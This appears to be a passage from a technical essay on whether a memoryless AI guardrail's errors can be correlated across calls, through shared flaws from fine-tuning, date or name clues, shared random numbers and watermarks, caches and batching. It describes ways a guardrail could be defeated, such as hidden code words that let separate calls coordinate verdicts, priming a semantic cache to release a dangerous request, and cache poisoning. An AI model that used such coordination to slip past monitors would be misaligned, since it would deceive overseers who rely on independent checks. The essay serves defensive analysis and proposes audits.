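| Nadaf: random directions removed during fine-tuning | 27.7% | 27.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: five heads reset, medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: five heads reset, financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% |
| Haseeb and Tahir: five heads reset, sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% |
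| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*: steering towards honesty, two methods | 40.7% | 24.2% and 20.8% |

The evidence has gaps. When Nadaf removed the persona directions, this also eliminated the bad advice that the model was supposed to learn, so the model may have lost the ability to represent a bad character at all. Removing the directions after fine-tuning eliminated only about a third of the misalignment. Nadaf also did not reproduce the security-course result in the models' answers. Models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers in 1.8 to 5.2% of cases, and those trained on the educational version did so in 4.5 to 8.0%. Haseeb and Tahir tested their intervention on only nine prompts.

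The shared cause also does not affect every answer. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes the misalignment as broad but uneven across questions. Suppose a shared flaw makes the chatbot's guardrail wrongly accept 27.7% of the 10,000 critical replies, the rate of misaligned answers in Nadaf's model. It would accept about 2,770 of them, so a harm that requires all 10,000 errors would almost certainly not occur, but one that requires 2,000 almost certainly would. If errors were instead independent and occurred at a rate of 1%, the chance of 2,000 errors would be below 10⁻¹⁸⁰⁰.

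### How far the evidence applies to the proposed predictor

Fine-tuned language models differ from the Scientist AI in ways that weaken the comparison. They first learn to imitate human text, including the words of reckless and malicious people, and the researchers then train them on deliberately bad answers. Bengio and colleagues do not start their predictor from a pre-trained language model, and their objective penalizes wrong answers. The experiments also score sampled text for malice, whereas the guardrail reports probabilities of harm. The experiments do not show that a predictor trained to match a posterior would underestimate harm across many queries.

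One of Nadaf's results supports the claim that dangerous predictors are rare. The loss had about seven times as much total curvature along the persona directions as along comparable random directions, and none of the persona directions was flat, so the loss penalizes movement along them more strongly. This is the favourable case in Remark B.4, although Nadaf measured a different loss in a different kind of model.

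A neural network uses the same parameters to produce every answer, so one small internal change can alter its answers on many unrelated subjects. This is enough reason not to assume by default that its errors are independent. Nobody has reported measurements on a Scientist AI, so the number of independent causes its errors would have is unknown. The evidence applies more directly to the short-term plan in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, which would adapt existing language models to serve as guardrails until a predictor trained from scratch is ready.

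Shared causes can also make errors easier to find and correct. Wang and colleagues could distinguish misaligned from aligned models by the activity of the toxic persona feature, sometimes before the problem appeared in sampled answers. Training on 200 benign examples fully suppressed the misalignment that came from insecure code. Such repairs may be incomplete, though. After Nadaf edited a fine-tuned model's parameters to remove the persona directions, the same small push as before brought the misalignment back.

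### Clues in the query

So far the errors have followed from fixed features of the queries, such as a nurse's voice. A predictor without memory can also change its behaviour over time, because a query may reveal when it was written, for example by including a date, mentioning a recent election or quoting an error message from a new version of a program. A name, profession or spelling habit can identify the user. The format of a request can show that it comes from a deployed guardrail rather than a developer's test.

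Suppose a predictor reports a tenth of the correct probability of harm whenever a query mentions a date after 1 January 2030. Every copy given such a date understates the risk. The date coordinates these errors as a stored counter would, although the copies exchange no messages and have no record of earlier queries. The numbered questions in the oracle example work the same way. A predictor at the exact optimum would not make this error, because a date would change its answers only as far as the evidence warrants. A real predictor may be trained on few queries with such dates, so the error would add little to its loss.

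*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* proposes safeguards against a hidden agent that rebuilds a persistent state from such clues. These safeguards suit questions about chemistry or the weather, where the query can leave out the AI. They are much harder to apply to the guardrail, whose queries are about what would happen if the scaffold released an answer. Such a query has to mention the system's own output, and assuming that the output has no effect would remove the harm the guardrail is supposed to estimate. Bengio and colleagues also allow the scaffold to include past queries in the context of these queries.

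The 2025 paper's other safeguard, a second instance that checks the answer, depends on the two instances making different errors. If both run the same parameters, a flaw that makes one underestimate the harm will make the other do so too. Training the second instance separately would help, but perhaps less than developers expect, since Nadaf's three models developed nearly the same internal change from different data. All three started from the same base model, so predictors trained from different initializations may have less in common.

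Developers can test for clues by sending the predictor pairs of queries that differ only in a date, a name or the format, where that detail should make no difference, and comparing the reported probabilities. Without memory or random sampling, the predictor will return the same probability for the same query in deployment, so the test results remain valid there. But developers can test only a small share of all possible queries, and they could easily miss a flaw that depends on a rare combination of details.

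## Shared random numbers, with text watermarks as an example

Dates and names link separate calls through the text of the queries, but shared random numbers can link sampled answers even if the queries have nothing in common.

### How a random number becomes an answer

In a language model, the network computes probabilities for each word, and a separate piece of code, the sampler, uses them to pick one. For a yes/no answer, the sampler can compare a random number u between 0 and 1 with the probability of "yes", as in the flood example. If there are more possible answers, it can divide the line from 0 to 1 into one segment per answer, each as long as that answer's probability, and return the answer whose segment contains u.

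Gumbel sampling instead draws a separate random number uᵢ for every candidate i and returns the candidate with the smallest value of −ln(uᵢ)/pᵢ, where pᵢ is the candidate's probability. Suppose "yes" has probability 0.7 and its random number is 0.4, while "no" has probability 0.3 and its random number is 0.8. The values are 1.31 for "yes" and 0.74 for "no", so the sampler returns "no". Across random draws, the sampler returns each candidate i with probability pᵢ.

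Two calls with the same seed use the same random numbers. Developers often fix the seed because repeatable output makes a program easier to test and debug.

### Auditing pairs of calls

Suppose each of two calls should approve a request with probability 0.01. Both approve 1 time in 10,000 if they draw separate random numbers and 1 time in 100 if they share one. As with the ten safety checks, an auditor who checks calls one at a time finds the same 1% rate either way, as long as each new pair of calls gets a new shared number.

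The auditor has to count joint approvals instead. If both calls approve with probability r, the chance of seeing at least one joint approval in n pairs is 1 − (1 − r)ⁿ. For 300 pairs this gives

- 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 if the calls share a number, and
- 1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.03 if they do not.

Seeing at least one joint approval in 300 pairs is therefore about 32 times as likely with shared random numbers as without them, while seeing none is about 20 times as likely without them.

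If the same sampler also handles questions with a probability near 0.5, a much smaller test is enough. Ten pairs of independent answers all agree in about one test in a thousand, whereas ten pairs with shared numbers always agree. The smaller test would also reveal calls that use a shared number in opposite ways, which the 300-pair test would miss because those calls never approve the rare request together.

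Both tests assume that the auditor has picked pairs that share numbers. If only one pair in a hundred does, joint approvals occur about twice in 10,000 pairs instead of once. In 30,000 pairs the auditor would expect six instead of three, but chance alone can produce six. The auditor can choose better pairs by knowing which calls could share a number, for example because they ran on the same server or belonged to the same request.

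### Coordination without information

Suppose someone chooses the queries q₁ and q₂, and the sampler draws u independently of both. A process inside the second call knows at most q₂ and u. Its best estimate of the first query is

P(q₁ | q₂, u) = P(q₁, q₂) P(u) / (P(q₂) P(u)) = P(q₁ | q₂).

The number cancels out, so the process gets no information about q₁ beyond what the text of q₂ provides. The answers can still be correlated, because the same u can favour "yes" in both calls.

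This limits what the calls can do together. *Parallel Repetition* (Holenstein, 2007) describes a task that shows the limit. Each of two players receives a bit and gives a yes/no answer. The answers should differ if both bits are 1 and match otherwise. For any fixed u, each player has one answer for each bit, which makes four answers in total. If the players' answers match in the three cases that require it, all four must be the same, so they also match when both bits are 1. With only shared numbers, the players can therefore succeed in at most three of the four cases, but they could succeed in all four if one could read the other's bit.

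The proof fails if the user chooses the second query after seeing the first answer, because that answer depends on u. Suppose the user picks at random between question A, which has a 20% chance of "yes", and question B, which has an 80% chance, and asks a follow-up only after a "yes". Given the follow-up alone, the probability that the first question was B is 0.8. If the predictor can also read that the shared number was 0.5, that probability rises to 1, because A would have returned "no". In a conversation, a shared number that the predictor can read therefore gives it some information about earlier turns.

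### How often two calls can agree

Two calls usually have different distributions, and neither has access to the other's. The total variation distance d between the distributions is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities. If the calls could exchange messages, they could reduce the probability that their outputs differ to d, the lowest any method can achieve.

Separate calls can coordinate yes/no answers without exchanging messages by using one shared random number. *Communication for Generating Correlation* (2019) describes a method in which each party compares the number with its own probability. If two calls should approve with probabilities 0.01 and 0.03, they disagree only when the number falls between those values, which happens 2% of the time.

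With more answers, using a single shared random number can fail badly. Suppose one call chooses evenly among the numbers 1 to 10 and the other among 2 to 11. The distance between the two distributions is only 0.1, but if both calls lay their answers along the line in order, the second always returns one more than the first, so they never agree.

Holenstein's procedure avoids this. The calls share a long list of random pairs, each made up of a candidate answer and a threshold between 0 and 1. Each call goes down the list and returns the first candidate whose probability, in its own distribution, exceeds the threshold. Consider the first pair on the list that at least one call accepts. Both calls accept a candidate if the threshold is below the smaller of its two probabilities, p and q, and at least one accepts it if the threshold is below the larger. The chance that both accept is therefore

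Σ min(p, q) / Σ max(p, q) = (1 − d) / (1 + d),

because the smaller probabilities add up to 1 − d and the larger ones to 1 + d. When both accept, they agree. They therefore disagree with probability at most 1 − (1 − d)/(1 + d) = 2d/(1 + d). In the example with ten numbers, the limit is 0.18.

This holds for every pair of distributions. *The Optimality of Correlated Sampling* (Bavarian, Ghazi and colleagues, 2016) proves that no procedure can guarantee a smaller limit for all pairs. In the proof, two players hold random sets, each including any given item with probability 1 − d, and each player must name an item from their own set. The best plan is for both to go through the items in an agreed order and name the first one they hold. With many items, they agree with probability (1 − d)²/(1 − d²) = (1 − d)/(1 + d). Some pairs allow much better agreement, as the yes/no case shows.

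Daliri, Musco and Suresh (2024), in *Coupling without Communication and Drafter-Invariant Speculative Decoding*, showed that for every pair of distributions, two calls using Gumbel sampling with shared random numbers give the same answer at least as often as two calls using Holenstein's procedure. In their example, shown in the table, one call chooses evenly between two answers and the other chooses evenly among those two and a third answer, so d is 1/3.

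| Method | Probability of the same answer |
|---|---|
| Independent random numbers | 0.33 |
| Guarantee for any pair at this distance | 0.50 |
| Holenstein's procedure | 0.58 |
| Gumbel sampling with shared numbers | 0.67 |
| Best possible with messages | 0.67 |

Daliri and colleagues applied this to speculative decoding, in which a small network drafts words for a large one to check. With shared random numbers, the two networks chose the same words nearly as often as they did under the standard method, which compares their distributions directly. An internal agent whose only goal was to make its answers match would therefore gain little from memory if the calls already shared random numbers.

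### A watermark that keeps each answer's distribution

Some providers link answers through random numbers on purpose. A text watermark is a statistical signal that a provider hides in a model's output to recognise that output later. A watermark is distortion-free if each answer, averaged over the possible secret keys, has the same distribution as it would without the watermark.

Kuditipudi, Thickstun and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distortion-free Watermarks for Language Models*, proposed an early scheme of this kind. It works as follows:

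1. The provider draws a long list of random numbers and a random order of the vocabulary. Together they form the secret key, which the provider shares with a detector.
2. For each answer, the provider's program picks a random starting point in the list.
3. The network computes the probabilities of the next word. The program lays the words along the line from 0 to 1 in the secret order and picks the word whose stretch contains the current number from the list.
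4. The program moves to the next number for the next word, and returns to the start of the list when it reaches the end.
5. To test a text, the detector compares it with every part of the list. Small numbers tend to produce words from early in the secret order, so the provider's text fits one part unusually well. The detector then draws new random keys to see how often a fit this good arises by chance.

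Each word's stretch is as long as its probability, so a single answer has the right distribution whatever the secret order is. Kuditipudi and colleagues also tested a variant that uses a close relative of Gumbel sampling. With two of their three models, they could reliably detect the watermark from 35 tokens (words or parts of words), even after random edits to 40–50% of them.

Answers that use overlapping parts of the list are correlated, and two answers to the same prompt that begin at the same starting point are identical. Kuditipudi and colleagues noted that a provider could avoid this by recording which numbers it had already used, but they chose random starting points so that the program would not need to keep this record. Random starting points require a much longer list. For 1,000 answers of 100 tokens, a provider with a record needs 100,000 numbers, while a provider using random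 starting points needs about ten billion to bring the chance of any overlap down to 1%. Detection time also grows with the length of the list.

A real provider may also use one key for a long time, whereas the definition averages over all keys. Suppose a model would choose evenly among N texts and the key determines which one it returns. Averaged over keys, each text has probability 1/N, but under any one key the model always returns the same text. Someone who holds the key can predict that text, which an unmarked model would produce with probability only 1/N. *SimpleMark* (2026) proves that a watermark can be perfectly distortion-free on average and still be detectable with near certainty by someone who holds the key. *Distortion-free Watermarks are not Truly Distortion-free under Watermark Key Collisions* (2024) argues that the guarantee fails when generations reuse a key.

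### Finding the link in a provider's answers

A user without the key can find the link by asking the same question many times. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Detection of Language Model Watermarks*, counted distinct answers to the prompt "This is the story of", which normally produces a different text every time. If the list has k starting points, n queries produce on average

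k × (1 − (1 − 1/k)ⁿ)

different texts. With 420 starting points, 1,000 queries give about 381 different texts instead of 1,000. This is the same idea as auditing pairs of calls, since each text could be genuine and only the repeats give the watermark away.

Other watermarks compute the random numbers from the key and the last few words of the answer. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *Can Watermarked LLMs be Identified by Users via Crafted Prompts?*, tested for these by asking a model to write a fixed string such as "abcd" before its answer, which makes the sampler reuse the same numbers. They measured whether changing the string shifted the answers to two similar prompts in the same way. For a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters, the similarity between the shifts was 0.02 without a watermark and 0.88 with one that uses Gumbel sampling. The test scored 0.01 or less on two versions of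 the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, in which the random numbers do not depend on the preceding words.

A provider can also create strong links between answers without intending to. *SOLO* (Guo, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studied applications that ask for ten answers to one question and treat agreement as a sign of confidence. It tested the watermark in vLLM, a program for serving language models. By default, this watermark computes the sampler's random numbers from a fixed key and the last four tokens of the answer. On trivia questions with short answers, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model gave ten identical answers to 99.9% of questions with the watermark and 36% without it. The size of the majority normally helps to tell right answers from wrong ones, but with the watermark it did no better than guessing.

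Longer answers can start to differ, but a shared phrase can make them agree again. If every answer contains the same four or more tokens just before its final choice, the sampler uses the same random numbers for that choice, whatever came earlier. Guo and colleagues call such a phrase a template funnel. They prove that, with Gumbel sampling, two answers that share a template funnel make the same final choice with probability at least (1 − d)/(1 + d), the same as the correlated sampling bound.

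They also calculate how much of the link remains under different remedies. Let κ be the probability that two answers use the same random number when they reach the same point. If two verdicts should each approve with probability 0.01, both approve with probability 0.01κ + 0.0001(1 − κ).

| Sampler | κ | Both approve | Pairs for a 95% chance of seeing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed key | 1 | 0.0100 | about 300 |
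| Two keys, the second used 10% of the time | 0.82 | 0.0082 | about 360 |
| A random key from a pool of 16 | 0.0625 | 0.0007 | about 4,200 |
| A different key for every answer | 0 | 0.0001 | about 30,000 |

Using a different key for each answer removes the link between answers but makes the watermark harder to detect, because the detector has to test every key. In one experiment on mathematics problems, the detector identified 51.6% of answers with a fixed key and 33.1% with ten keys. The provider can instead keep one key, record which word sequences the sampler has used, and switch to fresh random numbers whenever a sequence repeats. This also makes the answers fully independent, and the detector identified 28.6% of them. SOLO, the researchers' own version of this method, raises detection to 37.1% by computing the random numbers from sequences that different answers are less likely to share.

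SOLO keeps its record only while it handles one request. Separate requests share the provider's key, so their answers can still be linked. To remove that link without changing keys, the provider would need to keep a record from one request to the next. This would add state to the serving code, although the network itself would still have no memory.

### Who controls the number

In all these schemes, the provider's code links the calls. The sampler applies the random number after the network has computed its probabilities, so an internal agent cannot read the number directly. The agent also cannot choose the number or decide which calls share it. Developers can inspect the sampling code and log the seed of every call, which is much easier than detecting a link from the answers.

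Reasoning text weakens this separation. Many language models write intermediate text before they answer, and the network reads each word after the sampler has picked it. Those words carry information about the random numbers. Liu and colleagues used this effect to detect the scheme by Kuditipudi and colleagues, which they could not detect with their first prompt. In a second prompt, they asked the model to begin with a random letter, a number from zero to nine and one of four animals, which allows 1,040 openings. Most answers with the same opening had used the same starting point in the secret list.

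A network could use such words as a shared signal. Suppose a guardrail should approve a request with probability 0.01. It first writes one of 100 code words at random and then approves only if the word is "tiger", so each call still approves 1% of the time. But if two calls share the random numbers for their reasoning text, they write the same code word and always reach the same verdict, even if the sampler draws a fresh number for the verdict. The rule that links the verdicts is in the network's parameters, where developers cannot easily read it.

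Training that scores only the final sampled verdict would not discourage this, because the overall approval rate is correct. A developer could instead apply log loss to the probability of approval after each reasoning text. The correct probability is 0.01 whatever the code word is, so a network that predicted 0 or 1 would incur a very large penalty. The provider can also draw fresh random numbers for the reasoning text in every call. The two calls would then choose their code words independently, and both would approve only 1 time in 10,000.

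## Caches and batching on the servers that run language models

Fresh random numbers keep calls independent only if the server computes each answer separately. Many servers reduce computation by storing earlier answers or intermediate results and by processing several users' queries together. Anthropic's *prompt caching*, a guide to its programming tool Claude Code, states that "The model doesn't remember anything between requests" and then explains how the server reuses work from earlier requests. Both statements are correct because the service stores that work outside the network.

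A predictor can therefore be stateless as Bengio and colleagues define it, even when the answers users receive from a server also depend on what someone else asked a few minutes earlier or how busy the server is.

### Stored answers

The simplest cache stores each query with its answer and returns that answer whenever the same text arrives again. LangChain, a popular toolkit for building programs around language models, caches answers this way, according to *Statistical Independence Aware Caching for LLM Workflows* (Dai, Jia and colleagues, 2025).

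Suppose a network has a 50% chance of answering "yes" to a question, and a program asks it that question 100 times and counts the answers. With a cache, the network answers only the first call, and the other 99 return copies of that answer. Before the first call, each of the 100 answers still has a 50% chance of being "yes", because each is the same as the first.

| | 100 separate answers | One answer and 99 copies |
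|---|---|---|
| Chance that any given call returns "yes" | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average number of "yes" answers | 50 | 50 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 5 | 50 |
| Chance of between 40 and 60 "yes" answers | 0.96 | 0 |

If "yes" has probability p and every pair of calls has correlation ρ, the share of "yes" answers among n calls has variance

p(1 − p) × (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n.

A program can estimate the probability p that a model gives a certain answer by sending the same prompt n times and counting how often that answer comes back. If the calls are independent, the variance of the estimate is p(1 − p)/n. If each pair of calls has correlation ρ, the variance is multiplied by 1 + (n − 1)ρ, so the n calls are equivalent to n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent ones. When a cache returns the same stored answer to every call, ρ is 1, and 100 calls give one independent sample. If the stored answer expires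 after every ten calls, 100 calls give ten independent samples.

Many programs need the variation that a cache removes. If a model solves a programming problem in 20% of attempts, ten independent attempts include a correct solution 89% of the time, but ten copies of one attempt do so only 20% of the time. Dai and colleagues store a sequence of independent answers for each prompt and let the programmer specify whether a new call starts at the beginning of the sequence or continues with answers that the program has not used yet. When they tested this on a tool that repairs ambiguous programming problems, repeating a run on 100 problems cost nothing instead of $1.10, and doubling the number of sampled programs from 20 to 40 cost $0.84 instead of $1.68.

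A caller can often recognise a cached answer because a long answer is repeated word for word, and the operator can log every use of the cache. The network cannot read the cache because it does not run when the server returns a cached answer. If the network's original answer was wrong, everyone who asks the same question gets that wrong answer until the entry expires.

For the guardrail that averages over sampled explanations, an answer cache acts like a seed computed from the text of the query, so retrying a blocked request does not help. A cache that stores only approvals, however, changes the distribution of answers. If each fresh check approves a request with probability 0.01, the hundredth call with that request returns an approval with probability 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, because the cache keeps the first approval.

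### Answers to similar questions

A semantic cache also reuses a stored answer when a new question only resembles an earlier one. *A Three-Layer Caching Architecture for Low-Latency LLM Web Search* (2026) describes a typical design, limited to one user session. The cache converts each question into a list of 384 numbers and compares it with the lists for earlier questions. If the cosine similarity, a measure of how closely two lists point in the same direction, is at least 0.90, the cache returns the stored answer. "Weather India" and "India weather forecast" score about 0.94. Stored answers expire after five minutes. According to *From Similarity to Vulnerability* (2026), Amazon's cloud service and Microsoft share such caches across customers.

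This kind of cache changes the distribution of the answers. Suppose an exactly optimal predictor estimates the probability of harm at 0.001 for one request and at 0.2 for another that differs only in the dose of a drug. If the cache treats the two as similar, both receive the estimate for whichever arrives first. The guardrail then releases both if the harmless request comes first and blocks both if the dangerous one does. The order of the queries cannot matter for a predictor without memory, but it matters here, and someone who knows this can get the dangerous request released by sending the harmless one first.

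Raising the threshold does not fully solve the problem. *Similarity Is Not Validity* (2026) points out that a single constraint can make two very similar questions need different answers, so the similarity scores of right and wrong matches overlap. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested GPTCache, a widely known semantic cache, on prompts that never repeated, and every cached answer it returned was wrong. The paper's own system builds a response for the new prompt instead of repeating an old one. It handled over 97% of prompts from its cache with about 2% wrong matches, but when the verbs in the prompts also varied, the share it handled fell to 84% and errors rose.

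A caller can also write to such a cache deliberately. In the attacks that *Similarity Is Not Validity* studies, the attacker rewrites a question others are likely to ask, adding a few words that change the answer. These words barely change the list of numbers, so the cache later gives the altered answer to other users. As with exact copies, the network cannot read the cache. A process inside the network could put a misleading statement into an answer, but would have no information about which later questions the cache would match to that answer.

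### Shared openings of prompts

Language models read a prompt from left to right and compute intermediate values for each word, called key-value states. Many requests start with the same long instructions, so providers keep these values and reuse them. OpenAI says that its prompt cache works only when a new prompt begins with the entire stored opening, and that the model still generates a new response.

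In exact arithmetic, this changes nothing about the answer. Let g(opening) be the stored values. The answer is then

f(g(opening), rest of the query, u),

and g(opening) is the same whether the server computes it now or computed it an hour ago for someone else. The values contain no information beyond the opening, which the current query contains anyway. As long as u is fresh, the answers stay independent.

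The caller can still observe the link, because a reused opening makes the response start sooner. Gu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*, used this to test 17 providers in September and October 2024:

1. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, up to 25 times.
2. A second account sent a prompt that shared the first 95% of those letters, and the researchers measured the time until the first word of the response.
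3. For comparison, they timed new random prompts, which no cache could contain.
4. They collected 250 times of each kind and tested whether the two sets came from the same distribution. They counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests, with a stricter limit where they ran several tests.

Researchers detected caching at eight providers. At seven of these, unrelated customers shared a cache, so a customer could tell from a fast response that someone else had recently sent a prompt with the same opening. The researchers could not reconstruct other users' prompts word by word, because each guess had to match exactly and sending it added it to the cache, which spoiled any repeated measurement. After they informed the providers, at least five made changes, such as ending cache sharing between organizations.

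The network has no clock, so it cannot observe the delay, but rounding might let it detect that the cache was used. Anthropic's *Prompt Caching (beta)* states that caching does not affect output generation. However, for an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers, Gu and colleagues found that fast responses differed from normal ones by about 0.0001 to 0.00001 in each number. They suspected that the cache stored its values at lower precision. Even if a process inside a network could detect such differences, they would show only that somebody had used the opening recently.

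The risk is much greater if a developer reuses stored values outside their original context. *Accelerating Language Model Workflows with Prompt Choreography* (2025) describes a system in which several calls pass messages to each other and keep the internal values for each message. Suppose one call reads a confidential report and writes "approved". If a second call receives the stored values instead of just that word, it gets numbers that the network computed with the report in its context. According to the paper, these numbers may leak information about the earlier text. A network could both write information into the stored values and read it from them, without any of it appearing in the text of the query.

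### Several users' queries in one batch

Graphics processors are most efficient when they handle many requests together, so servers group waiting queries into batches. Rounding makes each query's result depend on the others in its batch, although in principle the results are independent. Computers round after every addition, so the order of additions matters. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. A processor may compute a sum as (a + b) + (c + d) when there are few requests and as ((a + b) + c) + d when there are many.

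Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, measured the effect on a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model. The researchers sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times, always taking the most probable next token to remove randomness from sampling, and received 80 different answers. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". When the researchers replaced the arithmetic with versions that always add in the same order, all 1,000 answers were identical.

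In *BlockLock*, Qi, Reviriego and colleagues (2026) kept one request fixed and changed only the other requests in its batch. With ordinary batching, pairs of outputs agreed 52.59% of the time. In a separate test of 188 requests that asked a model to call an external program, changing the shape of the batch altered the call in two. *Reproducible by Seed?* (2026) reports the same kind of dependence in models that generate images.

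The change in each probability is usually small, but it can matter near a threshold. Qi and colleagues found differences even between repeated runs of a single request on one type of processor. In one case, the score of a possible next word fell from 24.625 to 24.5, which changed the word that ranked first. If the score of "yes" rose by the same 0.125 while the score of "no" stayed the same, a reported probability of 1% would become 1.13%. A guardrail with a threshold of 1.1% would then give a different result.

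Requests in the same batch undergo the same changes in arithmetic, so their errors can be correlated. According to Thinking Machines Lab, only the size of the batch matters, so no information about one request's content passes to another. *Beyond Reproducibility* (2026) notes that a caller could in principle use the variation to estimate the provider's batch size or load. A network could influence the batch by writing longer answers, which stay in it longer, but a process in another call would have to detect the effect in the last digits of its own calculations.

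Some mixture-of-experts models could link queries more strongly. These models send each token to a few of many subnetworks, called experts. If the operator limits how many tokens each expert may handle per batch, one user's tokens can displace another's, so the answer to one query can depend on the content of others in the batch.

### Making answers reproducible

*The Token Not Taken* (2026) distinguishes randomness in sampling, which a fixed seed controls, from variation in the arithmetic, which needs a separate remedy. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CoRun*, state the goal as an equation. Let Y be the complete answer to prompt x with seed s, when C is the set of other requests, p the request's position in the batch and a the order of arrival. The server must guarantee

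Y(x, s; C, p, a) = Y(x, s; C′, p′, a′)

for any other requests, positions and orders. Their system processes each prompt alone, then generates the answers in batches that always have 256 places and fills empty places with dummy entries. Each request keeps its own stream of random numbers even if it moves to another place. They prove the equation step by step. Every run starts from the same values, and if two runs agree up to one word, they perform the same arithmetic and use the same random number for the next.

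The proof assumes that other requests affect only the shape of the computation, so it may not hold if there is a limit on tokens per expert. Zhao and colleagues also tested each model on only 32 prompts with at most eight output tokens, too few to reach the 103rd token, where the answers about Feynman first diverged.

In *LLM-42* (Gond, Kamath and colleagues, 2026), the server generates quickly and then checks the output in blocks of fixed size. If a token differs from the check, the server discards everything after the last matching token and continues from there. The server can apply this method only to the requests that need reproducible answers, whereas fixing the order of additions slows down every request in the batch. In a test with 11 requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer, total speed fell from 931 to 415 tokens per second with a fixed order of additions, but only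 to 911 with checking.

The table compares each method with ordinary batching. The models and hardware differ, so the rows are not directly comparable with each other.

| Method | Cost |
|---|---|
| Fixed order of additions, Thinking Machines Lab | 42 seconds instead of 26 for 1,000 answers |
| Fixed order of additions in SGLang, a program for running language models, tested by Gond and colleagues | 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second |
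| Prompts processed alone, then batches of fixed size, Zhao and colleagues | 32.6 milliseconds instead of 19.4 for one generation step |
| Prompts padded to fixed lengths, Qi and colleagues | 0.5 to 0.8% longer response time |

Qi and colleagues' low figure applies only as long as the operator keeps the size of the batch fixed.

### What an operator must do

Sampled answers must bypass answer caches and semantic caches. The main drawback is that the server has to recompute every repeated answer. If the predictor reports a probability without sampling, an exact-match cache is harmless, provided the operator clears it whenever the predictor changes.

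Each prompt cache should serve one user and reuse text only when a prompt's opening matches exactly from the first word. Gu and colleagues expect this to keep much of the speed gain, since different users rarely send the same long opening. A user's calls would still affect the speed of that user's other calls. To prevent that, the operator can delay responses that use the cache or turn the cache off, which is expensive. Anthropic's *Prompt caching* lists prices for its Claude Fable 5.1 model of $10 per million input tokens, $12.50 to store a million tokens for five minutes and $0.25 to reuse them. Sending an opening of 100,000 tokens 100 times in quick succession would cost $100 without the cache and about $3.73 with it.

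Each request also needs its own fresh seed, which the operator should log. If the arithmetic is reproducible, the operator can then rerun a sample of past queries with the logged seeds on a server with empty caches. Any answer that changes depended on something other than its query and seed. If 1% of all answers had such a dependence, 300 reruns would very probably reveal at least one, as in the audit of paired calls. Reruns would not reveal seeds that several calls shared, because the same seed reproduces the same answer, so the operator also has to check the log for repeated seeds.

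The operator must also keep the old hardware and software available for these reruns. Zhao and colleagues' guarantee does not cover changes to the processor type, the software version or how the model is divided among processors, so an answer can change after an upgrade even if no query influenced another.

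## Giving the predictor a record of earlier queries

Caches and batches link queries as a side effect of saving time and money, so operators can remove those links. Developers also add memory deliberately, because users want an assistant that remembers them and a guardrail may need a record of what it has already released. A record of earlier queries can be stored in the text of the new query, in a hidden state that the network carries forward, or in the network's weights if training continues during use.

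| Where the record is | What training on separate questions fixes | How an operator can check or erase it |
|---|---|---|
| Text of the new query | The answer, if training covered queries with such records | Read or delete the text |
| Hidden internal state | Only the answers given right after a reset | Reset the state, since its numbers are hard to read |
| Weights updated during use | Only the answers of the version that finished training | Restore the old weights |

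### Earlier queries written into the new one

If a program adds a list h of earlier queries and answers to the context x, the result is a query like any other. If training covered such queries, a strictly proper loss is lowest only when the predictor reports the posterior P(y | x, h), so the exact optimum still determines the answer. An agent inside the predictor could read the whole history, but at that optimum it could not use the history to choose a different answer.

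The right answer depends on how the history is worded. In the earlier example, rain in Laval has probability 0.5, or 0.9 if it rains in Montreal. If the context states as a fact that it rains in Montreal, the predictor should report 0.9. If the context states only that the system drew the answer "yes" when a user asked about Montreal, the predictor should report 0.5, because the draw depended on a random number, not on the weather. A program that copies sampled answers into the context as facts therefore presents random draws as evidence.

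A history is irrelevant to a question if P(y | x, h) = P(y | x). At the exact optimum, adding it changes nothing, which gives developers a test:

1. Ask a question with no history and note the reported probability.
2. Ask it again with several unrelated histories, including some very long ones.
3. Compare the reports.

The test doesn't require knowing the right answer, because if two reports differ, at least one is wrong by at least half the difference. For example, if a guardrail reports a harm probability of 0.02 with one history and 0.005 with another, the log-odds differ by 1.4, so at least one report is off by 0.7 or more.

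Developers have to choose histories that aren't evidence about the answer. Someone who has asked ten questions about sandbags probably lives near a rising river, so those questions are evidence about a flood. To avoid this, developers can have a program draw the earlier questions at random and say so in the context. A bad predictor can still pass the test if it answers 0.5 to everything, or if it reacts only to a rare entry that none of the test histories contains.

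Bengio and colleagues limit the length of the queries in their family, so a growing history eventually exceeds the limit. The program must then shorten or summarise it, and experiments with language models suggest that this can do a lot of damage.

### Chat models with notes about the user

Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues (*Recalling Too Well*, 2026) tested language models on 398 science and medical questions and 200 moral ones. For each question, they generated a conversation in which a user expressed a misconception that favoured a wrong answer. The models answered the question with no history, with the full conversation, or with short notes that one of three memory systems (Mem0, MemOS and Zep) had extracted from it. A user's mistaken opinion is weak evidence about the right answer, so accuracy should barely differ between these conditions. The table shows the accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-5.2,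 averaged over five runs.

| What the model received | Science and medicine | Moral questions |
|---|---|---|
| Question only | 87.9% | 94.8% |
| Full conversation | 87.9% | 89.7% |
| Notes from Mem0 | 85.7% | 55.7% |
| Notes from MemOS | 86.3% | 62.3% |
| Notes from Zep | 85.7% | 78.6% |

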